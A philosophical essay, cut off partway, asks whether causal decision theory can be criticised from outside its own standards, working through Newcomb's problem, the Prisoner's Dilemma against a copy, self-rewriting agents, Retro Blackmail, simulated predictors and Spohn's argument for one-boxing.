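# Can causal decision theory be criticised from outside? Consistency, argument and intuition in choosing a decision theory

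## What is causal decision theory, and which problems divide people over it?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and set out money accordingly. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In everyday life good effects and good news usually go together, so followers of the two theories mostly do the same things. They choose differently when an act is a sign of something it does not help cause, and philosophers have argued over such cases for more than fifty years.

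### Expected utility and the two formulas

Both theories build on expected utility. A decision theorist describes a choice by listing the acts open to the agent, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each act in each state. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. Her credence in a state is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident she is that the state obtains. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

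*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an online primer, gives the example of someone going for a walk when there is a 20% chance of rain. A dry walk is worth 10 to her without an umbrella and 8 with one. A walk in the rain is worth −5 without an umbrella and 2 with one. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so she should leave it at home.

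The umbrella example is simple because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a harder case. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would change his chances.

David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, avoided the mistake by choosing the states differently. Instead of "I pass" and "I fail", the student can consider "I would pass only if I studied", "I would pass either way" and "I would fail either way". These describe how his result depends on what he does, and studying has no effect on which of them is true. Lewis called a complete description of this sort a dependency hypothesis: it specifies how everything the agent cares about does and does not depend causally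 on her present acts. If K stands for such a state, A for an act, and u(A, K) for the utility of doing A when K obtains, the two theories come down to two formulas:

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K|A) · u(A, K)

The sign Σ means adding up the results for every K. P(K) is the agent's credence in K as she deliberates. P(K|A) is her credence in K conditional on her doing A, which is roughly the credence she would have in K if she learned that she was going to do A. The two formulas use the same utilities but weight them by these different credences. A causal decision theorist uses the same weights for all her options, because nothing she does can alter K. An evidential decision theorist lets the weights vary between options, because her choice may be evidence about which K is true.

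Two sentences about the Kennedy assassination, from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, illustrate the two ways of supposing something. The first, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did," is nearly certain, since Kennedy was shot. The second, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have," is a much bolder claim, and most people doubt it. To judge the second, we imagine changing Oswald's act, leave everything before it the same, and work out what would have followed. A causal decision theorist supposes her own acts in this way, while an evidential decision theorist supposes them as in the first sentence, as if she had learned that she would perform them.

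### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist who thought of it, William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed which she will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would one-box. The predictor has since left. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has a record of 99% accuracy, and the agent knows all of these facts.

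| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that dollars measure utility and that the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of chooser. For an evidential decision theorist, one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the box is full and two-boxing makes it 99% likely that the box is empty:

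V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. A causal decision theorist has some credence, p, that the box is already full, and she uses the same p for both acts:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever p is. For example, if she is sure that she will two-box, her p is about 0.01, and the expected payoffs are $11,000 for two boxes and $10,000 for one. She agrees with the evidential decision theorist about how much two-boxers can expect to receive, but denies that she would get more by one-boxing.

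The same conclusion follows from the dominance argument, which uses no probabilities. The opaque box is either full or empty, and nothing the agent does now can change which. If it is full, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. She gets $1,000 more in either case, so she should take both. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* adds a friend who can see into the opaque box but is not allowed to speak. Whatever the friend sees, she will hope the agent takes both.

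The student who refused to study also argued by dominance, and he was wrong, so a dominance argument must require that the states be independent of the acts. The two camps disagree about what independence means. Causal decision theorists require only that the act has no influence on the state, while evidential decision theorists require that it is no evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem the act has no influence on the state but is very strong evidence about it. Someone who already holds the causal view of independence will therefore find the dominance argument close to a proof, while someone who doesn't will think it repeats the student's error in a subtler form.

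The case of the silent friend is more awkward for evidential decision theorists. If an evidential decision theorist could look into the closed box, her choice would give her no further evidence about its contents, so she would take both boxes whether she saw a million or nothing. She knows this in advance, yet she takes only the closed box when she can't look inside.

Some people think a perfect predictor would settle the matter for one-boxing, since the only possible results would then be $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the causal reply that a person who one-boxes and gets her million would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. The problem also arises with a poor predictor. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) worked out how accurate the predictor has to be for the two formulas to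 disagree. If q is the accuracy, V(one box) is q × $1,000,000 and V(two boxes) is $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000, so one-boxing has the higher V when q is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

### Why anyone would be a causal decision theorist

CDT has defenders partly because EDT seems to go wrong in some cases. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one, set in a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people there have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, while everyone else has a 1% chance. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

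The causal formula recommends smoking, since it is worth an extra $1,000 to her whether or not she has the lesion. The evidential formula recommends refraining if deciding to smoke would raise her credence in the lesion by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Most philosophers find the evidential recommendation absurd, because refraining doesn't protect her from anything. Lewis wrote in 1981 that the noncausal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

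Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence. A person with the lesion will presumably notice that she craves a cigarette. Once she has noticed the craving, her decision gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT lets her smoke as well. The defence works less well if the craving is too faint for her to notice. The primer on Newcombology answers that someone who decides by thinking about decision theory, rather than by following her inclinations, still learns little about her lesion from the decision. That seems a fair reply for most real smokers, but it leaves EDT relying on a fact about psychology, whereas the causal decision theorist can simply say that the cigarette is harmless.

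The causal formula took shape over about ten years of this dispute. Nozick had presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles that decision theorists had taken for granted, dominance and maximising expected utility. At the time, they calculated expected utility with conditional probabilities, as in V. Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis in 1972 that the conflict would disappear if they instead used the probability that a state would obtain if the agent were to act. Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed this suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* and introduced the letters still used for the two quantities, V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. Lewis's version, which uses dependency hypotheses, followed in 1981. Several other formulations exist, and they all favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's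 problem.

### Playing against a copy

Some people refuse to draw lessons from Newcomb's problem because it depends on an improbable predictor. Lewis's 1979 paper was partly an answer to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory, two people who can't communicate must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

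Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, who reasons just as she does. The payoffs are those of the table above, with "my copy cooperates" in place of "the box is full". An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because the copy will choose as she does, and $1,000,000 each is better than $1,000 each. A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice can't affect what the copy does in another room, and defecting gets her an extra $1,000 either way. Two causal decision theorists therefore get $1,000 each, and both know this beforehand.

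Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same problem. One good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch, and a fellow prisoner is a rough replica. The prediction only has to be right a little more than half the time, so Lewis thought that ordinary people facing an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma might often be alike enough for it to count as a Newcomb problem. He called such dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". He would defect however similar the two players were.

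Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation outside academic philosophy. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the world, which don't influence each other but must give the same answer to the same sum if both work. In their view, a good prediction is tied to the act it predicts in much the same way. An agent who follows FDT therefore takes one box, since if she supposes that her procedure leads to one-boxing, she also supposes that the predictor foresaw it. She cooperates with her copy, since the copy runs the same procedure. But she smokes in the lesion case, as a causal decision theorist would, because a lesion doesn't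 model anybody's reasoning. FDT is less finished than its rivals. An agent who uses it has to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it doesn't in fact give, and Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would then be the case.

### Predictions that come too early

The later argument depends partly on when the predictor got her information. Suppose the agent hears about the game a week before the predictor studies her. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal decision theorist would then eagerly take a chance to bind herself to one-boxing. Binding herself in advance would cause the predictor to fill the box, so it is the right choice by CDT's own standard.

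Suppose instead that the predictor worked from a study of the agent as a small child, before she could have understood the game. By the time she can act, she can no longer influence the prediction. A past-initiated problem is a decision problem of this sort, in which a prediction, scan or copy that matters to the outcome derives from the agent as she was before she could choose or change herself. The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy also fits the definition if the copy was made early enough. One commenter on *Can you control the past*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that causal decision theorists who rewrite their own way of deciding will then one-box if the prediction came after the rewriting, but will still take both boxes if it came before.

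Lewis was right that the date of the prediction makes no difference to which option the causal formula ranks highest at the moment of choice. The predictor could just as well make the prediction during or after the choice, he pointed out, provided that the agent can't affect it. But the date does determine whether the agent ever had an earlier opportunity to get the million that she would recognise as one by her own standards, and in a past-initiated problem she never had one.

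### Criticism from inside and from outside

Critics of CDT can argue in two ways. Internal criticism uses only standards that CDT commits its defenders to. If a causal decision theorist's choices undermined one another, for instance, or had worse expected effects than other choices open to her, she would have to take the complaint seriously. External criticism relies on a standard that CDT does not commit them to. "You should have taken one box, because that would have been better news" is external, since CDT gives news no weight of its own. The observation that one-boxers are richer on average is also external, at least when a critic offers it as a test of rational choice. A bare judgement that some act is right, such as that a person facing blackmail ought to pay, is external too.

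It is not always obvious whether a criticism of causal decision theory is internal or external. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, thinks the debate over cases has reached an impasse and tries to get past it with a general principle about preferring some decisions to others. The principle is similar to the one behind the dominance argument, and he allows that one-boxers might object to it for that reason, though causal decision theorists will not. But the principle is not part of the formula for U, so one could call his criticism internal or external, depending on how much one takes a causal decision theorist to be committed to.

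The obvious weakness of external criticism is that its target can reject the premises. Schwarz, who defends CDT, acknowledges this in discussing a blackmail case on which he and Yudkowsky and Soares reach opposite verdicts. He writes that neither side can prove its judgement right "from neutral premises". Criticism of evidential decision theory has the same weakness. Lewis's complaint about managing the news assumes that an act deserves no credit for good news it did nothing to cause, and a convinced evidential decision theorist need not accept that.

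Still, it would be odd if a theory were safe from criticism merely because its followers could always answer in its own terms. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that tells an agent to pick the act that comes first alphabetically. Someone who followed it could answer every objection by saying that her act came first, and nobody would think she had defended the rule. CDT is a far better theory, with an attractive idea behind it and sensible answers to most ordinary choices. But when its followers are asked why they took both boxes or defected against their own copies, they also reply by applying their rule. If a theory is consistent and answers these cases by its own rule, what could show that it is wrong?

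## Why is it said that no reasoning can move a consistent causal decision theorist?

A causal decision theorist can treat the question of which decision theory to follow as one more choice, and answer it the way she answers the others. In a past-initiated problem, where the prediction derives from her as she was before she could change herself, this seems to put her beyond persuasion. The argument goes like this:

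1. A consistent causal decision theorist judges every option by its expected causal effects, and adopting another decision theory is one of her options.
2. In a past-initiated problem, nothing she can now do has any causal influence on the prediction.
3. So if she adopted a theory that takes one box, the opaque box would hold just what it would have held anyway, and she would leave $1,000 behind.
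4. By her own standard, then, she has a reason to keep CDT and no reason to give it up.
5. Reasoning can move a consistent agent only by giving her a reason that counts by her own standard, so no reasoning can move her.

However confident she is that the opaque box is full, she expects $1,000 more from keeping CDT than from switching, just as she expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking one. She would therefore refuse to switch even if it were free, and would pay up to $1,000 to stop somebody from switching her.

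Choosing a procedure for making decisions is itself a decision problem, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A change of theory can therefore count as an option, alongside taking one box or two. For a computer program that can edit its own code, adopting another theory is as definite an act as picking up a box.

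### An agent that can rewrite itself

In Arbital's example, such an agent follows CDT until 7am, when it gains the ability to rewrite itself. Later that morning it faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who works from a scan of its code or brain. As before, we assume the predictor is 99% accurate.

If the predictor scans the agent at 8am and makes the prediction at 9am, the scan will pick up any change the agent made to itself before 8am. An agent that still follows CDT at 8am can expect $11,000, and one that has turned itself into a one-boxer can expect $990,000. Rewriting itself before the scan causes this expected gain of $979,000, so CDT recommends that the agent do so.

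If the predictor scanned the agent at 6am and immediately filled the box or left it empty, rewriting the agent afterwards would be too late to change the box's contents. It would only make the agent give up $1,000.

In the remaining, less obvious case, the predictor scans the agent at 6am but doesn't make the prediction or touch the box until 9am. The scan lets the predictor work out that the agent will gain the ability to rewrite itself at 7am, how it will use that ability, and how the resulting program will choose. At 7am the prediction is still in the future, and if the agent becomes a one-boxer, a good predictor will have foreseen it. But according to CDT, the agent still gains nothing by rewriting itself. Nothing it does at 7am can change the 6am scan, and the predictor will draw the same conclusion from that scan whatever the agent does. Supposing an act causally means holding fixed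 everything the act doesn't influence, which here includes the 9am prediction.

| Time of the scan | Time of the prediction | Expected gain from becoming a one-boxer at 7am, according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 8am | 9am | $979,000 |
| 6am | 6am | −$1,000 |
| 6am | 9am | −$1,000 |

So it matters whether the act of rewriting is among the causes of the prediction, not when the prediction is made. If two predictors are at work at 9am, one may have looked at the rewritten program at 8am, while the other deduced from the 6am scan exactly what the rewritten program would be. They have the same description of the agent and reach the same prediction, but at 7am the CDT agent will have counted on influencing only the first.

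An agent in a realistic situation would seldom know which sort of predictor it faced. Suppose there is a chance c that the predictor will scan the agent at 8am, and that it will otherwise use the 6am scan. Becoming a one-boxer then gains $979,000 with probability c and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − c, so it is worth doing if c is greater than about 0.001. A CDT agent that sees a one in nine hundred chance of an 8am scan will therefore rewrite itself. The immovability argument applies only to an agent that is almost certain that its present acts make no difference to the prediction.

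### Son-of-CDT

A CDT agent that expects to meet many predictors will want to rewrite itself to take one box when the prediction derives from its rewritten self and two boxes when it doesn't. Arbital calls the resulting program Son-of-CDT. According to the page, if the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, Son-of-CDT would follow something like FDT towards predictions and copies that derive from it after 7am, and CDT towards those that derive from it before. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would cooperate with a copy made at 8am but defect against one made at 6am, even though the 6am copy also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and uses it to become exactly the same program.

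The agent doesn't need to know which problems it will meet. Soares and Fallenstein give a general recipe in which CDT recommends that the agent bind its future self to do whatever would have the best causal effects, as judged from the time of rewriting. In their example, an agent plays a game against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself before it is copied, and each of the two has another chance afterwards, before they play. Before the copying, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the copy will then be a cooperator too and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent misses that chance, CDT recommends against the same change after the copying, because each of the two now regards the other's decision as something it can't affect, even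 though they run the same program and will make the same choice. The agent still wants the same things, but it has lost its causal influence over what the copy will do.

A CDT agent would not install FDT outright, even though FDT agents also do well when the prediction rests on an old scan. An agent choosing at 7am cannot change what it was at 6am or what the old scan recorded. By causal reasoning, a successor that took one box when the prediction rested on that scan would forgo $1,000.

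The summary "FDT after 7am, CDT before" is approximate. Strictly, Son-of-CDT is whatever program would have the best effects if the agent installed it, which depends on who else is around. If somebody were paying agents large sums to choose alphabetically, a CDT agent would make itself do so. The summary fits the simpler situation in which other people care only about what the agent decides. CDT's followers would want to become something else, but whether that discredits CDT is a separate question. The immovability argument depends on the fact that some of CDT survives the rewriting.

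### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case, Retro Blackmail, in which the surviving part is expensive. A researcher known for honesty has access to the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can release a computer virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. Given this potential loss, the risk-averse researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher takes this into account when predicting whether the system will pay.

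Once the virus is out, paying costs the system $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million, so a system that follows CDT pays. Before the release, the system could rewrite itself into a program that never pays. Let d be its credence that the researcher will release the virus. It expects to lose d × $100 million without the change and d × $150 million with it. It uses the same d in both sums because the researcher is working from the original code, which the change doesn't affect. The change therefore has an expected cost of d × $50 million and no compensating benefit, so the system doesn't make it. The researcher can follow this reasoning by reading the original code, and so becomes confident of payment, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

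A system that would have refused loses nothing, because the researcher would never have released the virus. Yet the CDT system might even pay to avoid becoming such a system. If it is certain that the virus is coming, it would pay up to $50 million to prevent the change, and Soares and Fallenstein mention a payment of $49 million. It would then have spent $149 million in total and still believe it had come out ahead, because it thinks it would otherwise have lost $150 million.

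An earlier warning makes no difference, even if the system could rewrite itself a year before the researcher obtains any code. The researcher will obtain the original code, which the programmers finished before the system could make any choices, so the system can't causally affect the prediction by rewriting itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's ordinary blackmail case, the researcher instead reads the code that the system is actually running. There, a CDT system with some warning would pay for the chance to commit itself to refusing, because the researcher would see the commitment and not blackmail it.

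The report compares two ways the system could reason about Retro Blackmail. Both concern the imagined version of itself that the researcher consults by studying the old code. The CDT system reasons that what it does now has no effect on whether this other version protects itself. If the other version protects itself, the researcher will stay away whatever the system does. If it doesn't, the virus is coming, and the system had better remain free to pay. This is the same dominance argument as before, applied to changing code instead of taking a box. Soares and Fallenstein would like a theory that supports the opposite reasoning. On that reasoning, the other version is in the same position and will reach the same conclusion, so if the system protects itself, the other version will too. Anyone who studies the code will foresee this, and the blackmail won't happen.

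### A flaw by whose standard?

Soares told a puzzled reader that a CDT agent corrects whatever counts as a flaw by CDT's standards, and that this doesn't. The agent wrongly concludes that it is too late for the proposed repair to do any good. In his view, it has mistaken the absence of a causal connection for the absence of any connection, when in fact it and the researcher's model of it must come to the same decision.

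A causal decision theorist can ask by whose standard this is a flaw. She agrees that systems disposed to refuse do not get blackmailed, and that it would have been better to be such a system from the start. But she denies that this system could have brought that about once its original code was written. Anyone who says the repair would have worked must suppose that the researcher's prediction would have been different if the system had chosen differently. FDT allows that supposition and CDT does not, so Soares has described a flaw by the standards of FDT.

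Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), reached a similar conclusion about Newcomb's problem. One-boxers thought their millions showed that two-boxers were making a mistake. Two-boxers replied that the predictor had set the riches aside for irrational people before anyone chose. Lewis had hoped both sides would accept that a predictor can reward irrationality, but he found that one-boxers could consistently reject this. "So it's a standoff," he wrote. He thought two-boxers like himself could consistently keep their view, but he regretted having no neutral way to show that one-boxers couldn't keep theirs.

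Soares's complaint relies on a standard that Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, by which a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent who has it. CDT instead ranks particular acts by their effects, so a causal decision theorist can agree that refusing blackmail is a good pattern and giving in a bad one, and still pay. The complaint is an external criticism in the sense already explained, and it needs its own defence.

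The complaint is useful even if it persuades no CDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein were asking why the builders of an advanced AI system should bother with decision theory if a clever enough system could improve its own methods. They answer with Retro Blackmail, which shows that a system that starts with CDT will not repair itself in this respect. Even a programmer who is a causal decision theorist can accept that. Her choice of what code to write causally affects the researcher's prediction, because the researcher will study that code. If she wants the system to keep its money, then according to CDT she should build one that refuses to pay. The CDT system she would otherwise have built, despite having the same goals as her, would pay to stay as it was.

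### Reasons to switch and reasons to believe

To adopt a decision theory can mean becoming disposed to choose as it recommends, or coming to believe that it is true. The immovability argument is sound for the disposition. Acquiring a disposition is an act with advantages and disadvantages, and in a past-initiated problem the disadvantages are greater. But CDT is a theory about which acts to choose, not about what to believe, whether about decision theory or anything else.

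The online essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* has an example that distinguishes motives for belief from evidence. Suppose someone rewards you every time you honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. You then have a motive to get yourself to believe the conclusion, but no evidence that it is true. The $1,000 in Newcomb's problem gives the causal decision theorist the same kind of motive for staying as she is. She knows what becoming a one-boxer would cost her, but that is no evidence that one-boxers are mistaken. If a rich eccentric offered her $2,000 to become one, she would accept, but she wouldn't consider the offer an argument for EDT.

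The fifth step of the argument is therefore false unless "reason" means only a reason for doing something. Reasoning can also move people by giving them grounds for a belief. Someone who follows a proof doesn't first work out whether she would be better off believing the theorem. Similarly, a causal decision theorist might become convinced that her theory is false, and so change how she chooses, without ever weighing the change as an option.

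Listening to a critic is an act, so CDT can recommend against it. Suppose a causal decision theorist is about to choose between the boxes and thinks that a critic has a 10% chance of turning her into a one-boxer. Listening has an expected cost of $100, and if the conversation isn't worth that much to her, CDT recommends that she refuse to listen. But refusing doesn't answer the critic. An evidential decision theorist in the same position has a much stronger motive to avoid talking to Lewis, since by her reckoning a 10% chance of being converted to two-boxing has an expected cost of $97,900.

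A better reply is that some agents might have no beliefs about decision theory for an argument to change. A program that calculates U for each of its options and takes the highest cannot consider whether U is the wrong quantity. No reasoning could move such a program, but the same would be true of one that calculated V, whatever the merits of either formula. Human causal decision theorists, by contrast, hold their theory for reasons, such as the thought that nobody can affect what has already happened, or that it would be absurd to give up a harmless cigarette because of a lesion. They could come to doubt those reasons, and someone who already has some credence in a rival theory is easier to persuade.

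This doesn't tell us what would be good evidence against CDT. A determined causal decision theorist could insist that no verdict about a case and no general principle could ever count against the formula for U. But then she would be relying on a view about evidence that is not part of CDT. She would also have to explain why the smoker's case should count against EDT if verdicts about cases can't count against her own theory.

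### Consistent followers of other theories

Causal decision theorists have the same difficulty when they argue with anyone else. Soares and Fallenstein's example Evidential Blackmail is nearly a mirror image of Retro Blackmail. An agent that follows EDT thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains this rule. Once it arrives, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, and refusing is a sure sign that there is one. The agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays.

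A causal decision theorist will object that paying can't prevent a scandal and so wastes $100 million. Suppose she urges the agent to convert to CDT on the spot. It will calculate that converting would lead it to refuse, which would mean a scandal. By its own standard, converting is $50 million worse than staying as it is, the same margin by which the CDT system rejected the repair in Retro Blackmail. She could easily have persuaded it before any message arrived. An agent that is going to pay expects to lose $100.2 million in total, counting the small risk of scandal, while one that is going to refuse expects to lose $0.6 million, so an evidential decision theorist with warning would gladly make itself refuse.

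FDT agents are no easier to convert. An FDT agent considering a switch to CDT before choosing in Newcomb's problem will expect the predictor to have foreseen the switch, so it will expect about $11,000 if it switches and $990,000 if it doesn't. If a causal decision theorist points out that the box is already full or empty, the agent will agree but still take only one box.

Even the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet gives its followers no reason to leave it. Arbital notes that an agent using this rule to select a decision theory from a list will select Alphabetical Decision Theory, which comes before Causal Decision Theory and Logical Decision Theory. If that were a merit, the rule would have more of it than CDT, whose followers readily leave it when the predictor has yet to look at them. Arbital's writers prefer theories like FDT and count it in these theories'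 favour that their followers would want to keep them, but admit that this isn't enough. They compare it to maps of a city, which agree with one another if they are accurate but can also agree when they are all wrong.

### Arguments and the minds that hear them

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a more extreme case of a listener who can't be moved by argument. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this, adds it to the list of premises, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then asks it to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and the list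 keeps growing. The Tortoise lacks the habit of moving from premises to conclusions, and Achilles can't supply it by adding more premises.

In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky argues that a mind has to be built so that it actually adds a conclusion to its beliefs when it has the premises, and that no argument can give this ability to something that lacks it, such as a rock. The comparison with CDT is good up to a point. A causal decision theorist who is told that one-boxers get rich will add this to her beliefs. When she next chooses, she will put the new belief into the same formula, and the formula will still favour two boxes. She would need a different formula to choose differently, and further facts about who gets rich won't make her adopt one.

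Nobody concludes from Carroll's story that the Tortoise was right about the triangle. But critics of CDT shouldn't be too quick to compare their opponents to the Tortoise, because two-boxers could say the same of them. The critic accepts that the contents of the boxes are settled and that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, wants the money, and then leaves $1,000 behind. Each side thinks the other has failed to take an obvious step, and we can't tell from the story which of them has.

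A consistent causal decision theorist can also be compared to a counter-inductivist, who expects the future to be unlike the past. If you point out that his method has always failed, he will reply that it is therefore likely to succeed next time. Yudkowsky's essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) gives a more precise example. Two people draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One uses Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, and gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. The other starts with different assumptions about the barrel and arrives at 2/7. Both have updated on the evidence exactly as probability theory requires, so neither can show that the other is inconsistent. Most of us still think that the counter-inductivist is being unreasonable, which suggests that a consistent view can still be reasonably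 criticised.

The comparison is unfair to CDT in one respect. The counter-inductivist wants his predictions to come true and can see that they don't. The causal decision theorist wants money and can see that she has less than one-boxers do, but she has an explanation, which is that nothing she could have done at the time would have got her more. A critic has to show that this explanation is bad, which is much harder than pointing to a run of false predictions.

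In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, however good, there could be a mind that rejects it. He imagines a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. Someone could build a second mind just like it, except that a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor at the crucial moment and sets the voltage to −3. The second mind is possible, but its existence isn't evidence about the quality of the argument. Yudkowsky concludes that an argument's validity can't consist in the power to convince every possible mind.

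The possibility of an agent whom nobody could argue out of two-boxing is not good evidence that two-boxing is right, or that the question has no answer. A later essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, discusses a similar inference about morality. It mentions someone who used Yudkowsky's point, that no argument would convince every possible mind, as a decisive refutation of the view that there are moral truths. The essay replies that the point applies to mathematics and science as well. There could be a mind that would never accept that 7 divides 91, but few people would take that as a reason to doubt that it does.

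## Can causal decision theory be criticised by its own standards?

The argument that no reasoning can move a causal decision theorist assumes that she is consistent. In one sense she clearly can be, because CDT is logically consistent. At any moment she has one set of credences and one set of utilities, and the formula for U turns these into a single number for each act, so it never ranks taking both boxes above taking one and also below it.

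Dynamic consistency is a more demanding standard, which requires an agent to be willing to carry out later the plan she rationally chose earlier. A causal decision theorist can fail to meet it. Before a predictor scans her, she would pay to bind herself to taking one box, but afterwards she would rather take both. Critics who judge CDT by its own standards mostly look for inconsistencies of this kind, or for deals that its followers accept despite a foreseeable loss. Others argue that the causal decision theorist has misunderstood her situation, and that CDT already tells her to take one box.

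### If the predictor runs a simulation

Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent facing the boxes, and puts the million in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated agent has the same experiences as the real one and can't tell that she is simulated. An agent facing the boxes should then have some credence, s, that she is the simulated one. If she is, the predictor has not yet filled the opaque box, and her choice will help to cause what goes into it.

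She can now apply CDT in the usual way, treating what the other version of her does as fixed. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the real agent to get an extra $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected utility when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which is to say, when s is greater than 1/1001, or about 0.1%. If there is one simulation and one real agent, and she has no idea which she is, s is 1/2 and CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500.

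The derivation assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. If she wants money only for herself, and will cease to exist when the simulation ends, she gains nothing by getting the box filled. The derivation also assumes that the agent can't rule out being the simulation. But a predictor who relies on a personality test, or who proves a theorem about a program's code, doesn't create a simulated agent that she might be. A Newcomb problem only requires a predictor who does slightly better than a coin toss, and that would hardly require a full simulation.

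The threshold also depends on the stakes. In Retro Blackmail, suppose the researcher simulates the system's response to the virus, and the real system would pay the $100 million. If the system is the simulation, refusing saves the real system $100 million, because the researcher never releases the virus. If it is the real system, refusing costs it an extra $50 million. So CDT recommends refusing only if the system's credence that it is the simulation is above one third.

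This argument is internal, since it uses only the causal formula and a question about who the agent is. For the same reason, it isn't an objection to CDT. A causal decision theorist can accept all of it, take one box when she thinks she may be a simulation, and take both when she is sure she isn't. The argument does weaken the claim that her present acts can't influence a prediction in a past-initiated problem, because a predictor can run a simulation from an old scan, and the agent now deliberating may be in that simulation.

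### Spohn's case for one-boxing

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box even if they are certain they are real. He had been a two-boxer since 1976. The standard explanation of why two-boxers end up poorer is that the predictor rewards irrationality, but this came to sound "self-pitying" to him.

He starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours and do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the reward depends only on the result. You would gladly be ill for an afternoon for that much money. But by noon the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink. You know this now, so it seems you can't form the intention.

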